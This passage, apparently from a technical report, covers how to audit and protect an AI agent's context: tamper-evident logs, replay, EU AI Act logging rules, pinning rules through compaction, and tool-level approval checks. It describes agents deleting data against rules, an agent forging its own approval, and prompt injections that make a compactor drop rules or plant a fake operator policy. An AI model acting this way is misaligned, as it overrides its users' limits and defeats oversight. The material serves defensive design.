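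The operator should also keep the harness code, because it determines how the pieces fit together. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of communication between models, stored hashes of its prompts. Prompts rebuilt from templates matched those hashes, so the text was exact. But the study had not archived the source code for every past run, so it could not fully specify all of them.

Like a context viewer, such a record can't show text that the provider adds or encrypts.

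The auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the record. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that logs every model call and tool execution in files that it only adds to during normal operation. This protects against accidental changes, but someone with access to the files could still edit them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that also has a chain of hashes, and a program that finds the first broken link in the chain.

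Even a hash chain doesn't stop an insider who can rewrite the whole file, because she can recalculate every hash after her edit. The operator can guard against that by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, who can later show that the chain has changed.

### Documents that change after the agent reads them

A stored copy of a retrieved passage shows what the model received, but not whether the passage was out of date. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a company's risk threshold to approve a supplier. An auditor later discovers that the company had replaced that threshold long before the approval. The search index contained both versions of the policy, and no record shows which one the agent used.

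ContextNest is an open specification for storing documents that agents consult. Every version of a document gets a content hash, and the versions form a chain:

chain hash(*n*) = SHA-256(chain hash(*n* − 1) : content hash(*n*) : version number : editor : time).

Changing an old version, or its recorded editor or date, invalidates every later link. Whenever someone publishes a document, the system saves a checkpoint listing the current version of every published document. An auditor can use a checkpoint to rebuild the collection as it stood at that moment.

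Each time an agent retrieves a document, the system logs the document's address, version, author and last edit, along with the current checkpoint and the time of access. An auditor could settle the supplier case with this log, but could not tell from it what was in the model's context at step 80, because a document retrieved at step 12 may have left the context at step 66. For that, the auditor also needs the record of requests.

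Live data, such as open support tickets, is harder to preserve. By default, ContextNest can log a hash of the result without keeping the result itself. An auditor can use the hash to check a copy of the result, but can't recover the result from it. An optional staging area also keeps the text. Sulpovar and colleagues say this would let an auditor reconstruct the evidence six months later, but the default retention period is 30 days. An operator would have to extend that period, or someone would have to mark the item for keeping before it ends.

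Running the same search again cannot reliably show what the model saw. In one experiment, researchers ran 50 queries 20 times each on a collection of 1,060 documents, deliberately rebuilding the search index in different orders. A common kind of search by meaning returned different sets of documents for 40 of the queries, while keyword search returned the same set for each query every time. Results might vary less with a stable index.

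The first author's company develops ContextNest, and the researchers had scheduled but not yet run their test of whether it detects tampering. The hash chain is a standard technique, so the tamper detection will probably work. It is much less certain whether companies will keep their documents in such a system.

### What an ordinary trace leaves out

Many operators already trace their software, and OpenTelemetry is an open standard for doing so. It records each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and labelled details. For a call to a language model, these details can include the model's name and the number of tokens.

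OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also has fields for the system instructions and the model's output, but they are opt-in. If they weren't turned on, the auditor may have little more than the token counts, which can show that a compaction happened but not what it removed.

With message capture on, a trace could hold most of what the auditor needs. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains on its blog that version 1.37 of the conventions replaced separate events for each message with one field each for the instructions, the input and the output. If the harness fills in these fields from the request it actually sends, the span for step 80 contains the readable part of the active context. But each span then repeats the whole history, which gives operators a reason to shorten the messages or leave capture off.

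Prompts may also go unrecorded for privacy reasons. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captures prompts to let operators turn capture off, partly because users may type personal information. The conventions are also unfinished, and OpenTelemetry still lists their status as "Development". TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, notes that support for capturing content varies between programming languages.

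Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a fuller record helps in finding the cause of a fault. Their harness records every transfer of information, including compactions, memory writes and handoffs to subagents. They created 120 normal runs and 120 faulty ones, such as runs where a compaction dropped a constraint. Using the full records, a program found the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. It found the step in 16.7% of them using a log of tool calls alone, and in 10.8% using OpenTelemetry-style spans.

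The gap is probably much smaller in practice, because the researchers designed both the faults and the records meant to catch them. But the result for tool calls alone fits the deletion case, where the cause was a compaction, not a tool call. The fuller records were also small, averaging 524 bytes each, because they contained hashes and labels and the text was stored separately.

### What replay can establish

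An auditor who has the request may want to rerun the session. A language model can give different answers to the same text, so a new run may not repeat the deletion. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that avoids this by storing each response under a hash of the entire request. During a replay, the harness rebuilds the request, finds the matching hash and reuses the old response without calling the model.

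In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. A successful replay of the worked session would confirm that this harness code, with these responses, produces the recorded context at step 80. It would not show why the model chose to delete the directory, or how likely it was to do so. Nakajima claims only that the log is reproducible, not that the agent's behaviour is.

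If the model is still available, the auditor can estimate that likelihood by sending the same request many times. He can then add the missing rule and repeat the test. Suppose the agent deletes the directory without asking in 30 of 100 runs without the rule and in 5 of 100 with it. At most 5 of the 30 deletions would then have happened anyway, so the missing rule was necessary for at least

(30 − 5) / 30 ≈ 83%

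of them. This is strong evidence against the compactor, though with 100 runs each figure could be off by several points. The auditor still can't prove that the original deletion was one of the 83%.

ActiveGraph shortens such experiments by reusing the stored responses up to the point of the change. If the auditor changes step 150 of a 200-step session, he has to rerun only the steps from there on. But the agent may then open a file it didn't open the first time, and the log has no response for that, so he would need a copy of the files as they were at step 150.

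Even the exact text of a request may not be enough to reconstruct a single step. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept cached states from an abandoned branch of a session. In 25 of 63 cases, these states changed a protected decision, even though the request did not contain the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. An auditor who sends the same text to a fresh server could therefore get a different answer from the original, and a log of requests would not show why. Operators who run their own models can record which cached states the server used.

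After the provider retires the model, the auditor can still rebuild the context, read the response and replay the harness, but he can't rerun the request on the same model. If he ran it on a newer model, he would mainly learn about the newer model. Operators of open-weight models can avoid this problem by archiving the weights.

### What EU law requires

Sulpovar and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as one reason to keep auditable records of what an agent consults, though the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the active context.

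Its logging rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. An ordinary coding agent would normally fall outside them. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. (In the Act, the provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, often not the company that runs the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.)

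A regulator could ask for a record of a compaction that drops a safety rule, since that is arguably an event relevant to identifying a risk. But the Act does not mention prompts or context windows. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, and these include the input data that led to a match.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It's hard to see how someone could do this well for an agent whose rules may have dropped out of its context. But a provider could argue that a stop button, good instructions and a log of actions are enough, and the article doesn't clearly rule that out.

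Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. A deployer holding an encrypted summary that only the model's developer can read would have a good argument that the readable text is outside its control. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

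None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of keeping text

Storage is cheap for agents that work with text. If an operator runs 1,000 sessions a day, each the size of the worked session's first 66 steps, and keeps the compact record for six months, it would accumulate about 170 gigabytes. Storing that costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, while the model's input for a single session costs nearly $3. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes for a session with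 a thousand transfers.

The more serious problem is that the archive collects everything the agent has read, including customer records, passwords in configuration files and the operator's own system prompt, so a thief would get it all at once. EU data-protection law also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Article 19 of the AI Act makes its six-month minimum retention period subject to that law. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't establish which safeguards would resolve it while keeping the record good enough for an audit.

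Storing each piece once makes deletion easier. If a customer asks the operator to erase her address, the operator can delete one piece and leave the hash, and the record will still show that something was there. The pieces have to be small for this to work well. If the address and the supervisor's rule are in the same message, deleting the message removes both.

The remaining hash can also reveal the address, because someone who suspects a particular value can hash it and check for a match. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values, and a single graphics card can test them all in seconds. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest hashing sensitive identifiers with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can test guesses. They keep the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access.

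Restricting who can read the archive is a better way to protect secrets than not keeping one. The auditor rarely needs every session, so an operator could keep the text of routine sessions briefly and keep it much longer when the agent deleted something, spent money or sent a message outside the company. In the worked session, when the agent deletes the directory at step 80, the harness would have to preserve everything back to step 3, because the rule and the compaction that lost it both came before the deletion.

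## Can an agent's context be organised so that its rules stay in force and people can check it?

With a good record, an auditor can find out months later that a compaction lost the supervisor's rule. A harness can prevent that loss by storing the rules separately and adding them back after every compaction, so they stay in the context even if the summary omits them.

### Pinning rules outside the summary

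Chen's ConstraintRot benchmark measured how often agents break rules after compaction. Chen also proposes a remedy, Constraint Pinning, in which the harness copies each rule word for word into a buffer that the compactor can't change. After each compaction, the harness puts the rules back into the context and checks that they are there.

In the main test, pinning the rule reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The rule took up about 47 tokens, which would be about 0.3% of the context at step 67 of the worked session.

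A rule that is always in view could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested whether agents would carry out permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of these with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history.

Pinning also helps when someone deliberately tries to remove the rule, which they can do by putting an instruction to the compactor in a web page or tool result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the first such instruction Chen tried, but another, which told it to drop policy notes to stay within the token budget, led to violations in 65% of runs. With pinning, violations stayed at 0% under the simpler attacks. Pinning should also work against the stronger one, because the compactor has no access to the buffer.

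The method failed when the attacker targeted the agent instead of the compactor. Chen added a fake operator message to the recent conversation, announcing a new policy that replaced the pinned ones. Violations rose to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no message could override reduced this to 10%. The model receives both the rule and the fake update as text and can't reliably distinguish which has real authority. Chen concludes that operators need a way to assert their authority outside the text.

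Pinning also requires an explicit rule that the harness can copy word for word. A supervisor who rejects three deletions in a row has made her wishes fairly clear, but she hasn't stated a rule that the harness could pin.

### Who writes the list of rules?

The system also has to detect when a message contains a rule. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives. The model also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret phrases like "do that from now on", and the existing list of rules, so that it doesn't add one twice. They prompt it to record an instruction only if it would clearly still apply several turns later, after the user had moved on to something unrelated. For each rule, the model writes a one-sentence version and quotes the user's words. After a compaction, the harness adds the list to the summary.

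The list contained the test rule in 90.3 to 95.1% of conversations, depending on their type. Models then followed the rule in 93.4 to 96.3% of answers, compared with about 54% when they had only an ordinary summary. Each question had two possible answers, and models that had never received the rule picked the right one about half the time. The extraction took at most 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens of conversation.

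The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, such as waiting for approval before making a change. It missed 12% of these on average and 17% in ordinary chats. It reads only user messages, which stops a malicious web page from adding a rule to the list but also makes it miss a company policy the agent loads from a file.

A supervisor could check such a list quickly. Twenty rules of 15 words each take a little over a minute to read, compared with about six minutes for the summary in the worked session. Wang and colleagues measured what models did with the list but did not test whether people could spot errors in it.

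### Sorting the whole context by type

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) sorts every line of an agent's stored knowledge into one of five types. Its program keeps constraints and procedures word for word, compresses beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. A second program checks the result for every constraint and restores any that are missing. If the constraints don't all fit, it marks the output as unsafe.

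They tested this on real configuration files for agents. With the prompt from Claude Code's /compact command, Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the safety rules in 20 files after one compaction to half the length, and 10% after five compactions. The typed method kept 100% after one and 96% after five. But the researchers counted only rules that their classifier had labelled as constraints, and the method pins exactly those rules, so its high score is largely a result of its design.

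The classifier is therefore the weak point. GPT-5.4-mini recognised all 50 safety rules when they were worded as orders, but 62% when the same rules were worded as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". That share rose to 90% when the model was asked instead how much more likely an unsafe action would be without the line.

The file listing from step 12 of the worked session contains a fact of this kind, that another project uses the directory. The extractor that Wang and colleagues built would not record it, because it isn't an instruction and it came from a tool. The typed method might record it, and the agent would then still have it when it considered the deletion at step 70.

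The typed policy had a mixed effect on task performance. In a simulation of airline customer service, agents completed 34.2% of tasks with the full text of the company's policy, 26.5% with the typed version and 15.4% with only the first half of the text. In a retail simulation, agents did best with the typed policy, completing 37.7% of tasks, compared with 28.6% with the full text.

The protected text can also outgrow the space available. The smallest safe budget is

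*B*min = total length of all constraints and procedures.

In 1.4% of configurations, these two types made up over 40% of the text, which brought *B*min close to the limit. The program marked 28% of these configurations as unsafe and kept every rule in the others. When Zerhoudi and colleagues removed the final check, the same configurations appeared to retain all their rules but had lost an average of 57% of them. (The paper doesn't give the number of configurations behind these percentages.)

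An operator who saw that perfect score would have had no reason to investigate. The check therefore has to compare the finished context with the original list, and the harness has to stop if anything is missing. Often the harness could allow more space for the rules. After its first compaction, the worked session has room for another 163,000 tokens, so it would not need to cut a rule to save 50 tokens.

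### Revoked, conflicting and mistaken rules

Wang and colleagues define a standing rule as one that lasts until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends. But their extractor can only add to the list of rules, so the list can keep rules that should no longer apply.

Suppose the supervisor types "ask before deleting" at step 3 and "you can delete log files without asking" at step 40. The extractor might record the second message as a new rule, and the model would then have to work out how the two rules fit together. It might instead treat the message as a one-off instruction and not record it, and the agent could start asking about log files again after the next compaction.

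An outdated permission is more dangerous than an outdated restriction. Two of the 15 test rules in CONPACT contradict each other, though the researchers tested them separately. One is to make changes without asking for confirmation, and the other is to show each change and wait. If a supervisor gave the permission in the morning and the restriction in the afternoon, the list would contain both, and the agent might act on the old permission.

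Mistakes also last longer. If the supervisor writes "don't delete anything yet" about one folder and the extractor records a ban for the whole session, the harness will reinsert that ban after every compaction. The experiments didn't cover any of these cases. Chen did pin a rule among 15 irrelevant ones without causing violations, so a long list isn't necessarily a problem.

Zerhoudi and colleagues give more weight to lines from the system prompt than to lines from users, tools or retrieved documents. This weighting affects which lines the program protects, but it doesn't determine which of two protected rules applies when they conflict.

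A harness could handle rule changes by giving each rule a status and a link to any earlier rule it replaces, then inserting only the active rules into the context. The extractor could add restrictions on its own, but the supervisor would have to confirm any change that removed or loosened one. If the extractor made a mistake, the usual result would then be an unnecessary question to the supervisor rather than a deleted directory.

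### Making the rest of the context easier to inspect

A list of rules covers only a small part of the context. The harness Lewis built makes the rest more predictable by shortening it according to fixed rules once the prompt fills half the window. The four newest tool results stay complete, and the permitted length of older ones halves each time their age doubles. User messages don't change, so the harness would keep the instruction "ask before deleting" word for word but shorten a long file listing from step 12.

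The package that includes this method helped when the context window was small. With a window of 49,152 tokens, a model solved 72 of 316 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro with the package and 31 without it. With a window of 262,144 tokens, it solved 99 with the package and 101 without it. On another benchmark, three other open models with a small window also solved more tasks when they used the package with the same settings, in one case 53 instead of 22. Lewis compared the package with a harness that stopped when the window was full, not with one that wrote summaries.

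Lewis argues that the method is easy to audit because the same record always produces the same shortened view. This is reasonable, but the study measured only how well the agents did their tasks, not whether an auditor could follow the changes.

Other harnesses archive the original text and let the model recall it. In the NVIDIA study, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on finance questions under a tight limit more than doubled when it managed its own context this way. Part of that gain may come from choosing when to compact, because the model rarely reopened its summaries. The study didn't test whether a supervisor could use the archive to check the summaries.

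*Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) organises the agent's work in ordinary folders. Each stage of a job has a numbered folder containing a plain-text file that describes the stage's inputs, task and outputs. The agent saves its results in that folder, and a person can read or edit them before the next stage begins. Rules that apply to every run are in separate folders from the material that changes. The agent can reload a rule from its file at each stage, so repeated summaries don't have to preserve it.

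This design suits work such as turning research into a script, where someone reviews each stage anyway. It would be awkward for a 66-step debugging session, because it has no automatic recovery from errors and people make the decisions between stages. The paper describes working implementations and early experience from practitioners, and its argument that the design is readable rests mainly on long-established principles of software engineering. A supervisor also can't tell from the folders alone whether the agent loaded a particular file, so she would still need to see the request.

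Another option is to keep the whole context short, which for Belcak and colleagues means roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. They report that frontier models working within short contexts lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks, and that performance on software engineering didn't collapse even when each context allowed at most one action. They argue for short contexts mainly because of cost, speed and accuracy, not because people could read them more easily.

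At 240 words a minute, a person would need 50 minutes to read 16,000 tokens and 2.6 hours to read 50,000. Both are much shorter than the 9.4 hours for the worked session, but still far too long when an agent is waiting for an answer. Short contexts also require more compactions. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the worked session would compact every six steps, or 11 times by step 66. Any compaction could lose a rule without lowering the task score, so an operator who chooses short contexts has more reason to pin the rules.

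### Enforcing a rule outside the context

All these methods put text in the model's context and rely on the model to comply. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule after compaction in their mailbox experiment, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The deletion tool carried out every request without approval. A tool that required the user's approval would have blocked all those deletions, whatever the summary contained.

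Chen writes that systems for enforcing policies at runtime assume the rule is present when the agent decides. That is true of a monitor that has to find the rule in the conversation, but a check in the tool's own code doesn't depend on the context. For example, ConstraintRot's grading program could block a violation if it ran before each tool call instead of afterwards.

The following table applies this idea to rules from the two benchmarks.

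| Rule | Possible check outside the context | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval before making a change | The tool requires approval | Proposing sensible changes |
| Never email anyone outside the company | The mail tool checks the address | Not asking a colleague to forward the message |
| Buy nothing above $100 | The purchasing tool checks the price | Not splitting one purchase into several |
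| Don't open the confidential folder | The operating system denies access | Handling the same information found elsewhere |
| Don't write my phone number in a file | A program searches the text for the number | Not spelling the number out in words |
| Search the web before answering | The harness holds the answer until a search has run | Using what the search found |
| Cite primary sources | A list of approved sites, at best | Judging whether a source is primary |

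Programs can enforce a rule well when a violation is visible in the action itself, such as in an address, a price or a file path. They do much worse when the violation depends on meaning or purpose. The rule "Don't delete anything another project needs" falls between the two. The tool can require approval for every deletion, but someone still has to know about the other project.

A check also has to cover every route to the same result. An agent that can't use the deletion tool may still be able to delete the files with a Python script. The safest solution is to remove permission to delete files from the account the agent uses, so that the script fails too.

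Approval also helps only if the supervisor reads what she is approving. Claude Code users rejected whole plans far more often than individual permission requests, so a mail agent should collect its suggestions in one readable list and ask for approval once, instead of asking hundreds of times.

Finally, the approval shouldn't be given as text in the conversation, because an agent can write that text itself, as one did in the mailbox experiment. If the tool accepts approval only through a button in the interface, neither the agent nor a forged message can supply it. For this one rule, the button provides the separate channel that Chen thinks operators need.

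### A worked check for the inbox rule

Suppose the user of that mailbox tells the agent, "don't act until I tell you to". The harness stores her exact words in the list of rules, with the time and the status "active". The mail tool also has a setting that requires approval for deleting or archiving, but not for reading. The setting is on by default, so it works even if the extractor misses the rule.

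After each compaction, the harness adds the active rules to the summary. Before it sends the request to the model, it searches the complete text for the user's exact wording of those rules. If the wording is missing, the harness holds the request, inserts the wording again and repeats the search. If the second search also fails, it pauses the agent and alerts the user.

The search shows that the rule is present, not that the agent will follow it. To test that, the operator can copy the new context, connect it to a dummy mailbox and tell the agent to keep going. If agents without the rule delete emails in 37% of runs, as they did in the original experiment, five independent test runs would reveal the problem with a probability of

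1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90%.

If the agent has the rule but still deletes emails in 13% of runs, five runs would include a deletion only about half the time. Each run also has to be fairly long, because a deletion can come at any point, so the test is more useful before the operator releases the agent than after every compaction. Five runs without a deletion wouldn't justify turning off the approval setting.

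| What goes wrong | What stops the deletion |
|---|---|
| The summary drops the rule | The harness adds the stored copy, and the tool still requires approval |
| The extractor never records the rule | The search has nothing to look for, but the tool requires approval by default |
| The agent has the rule and tries to delete anyway | The tool blocks the call and adds the email to a list of suggestions |
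| The agent writes its own approval | The tool accepts only the button |
| The agent tries to delete through a script | The mail server refuses, if the agent's account can't delete |

When the user approves a list, the tool deletes only the emails on it, using an account that the agent can't access. It checks before each deletion that the approval still stands. She can withdraw her approval from her phone halfway through, and the tool will stop before the next email even if the agent hasn't received her message.
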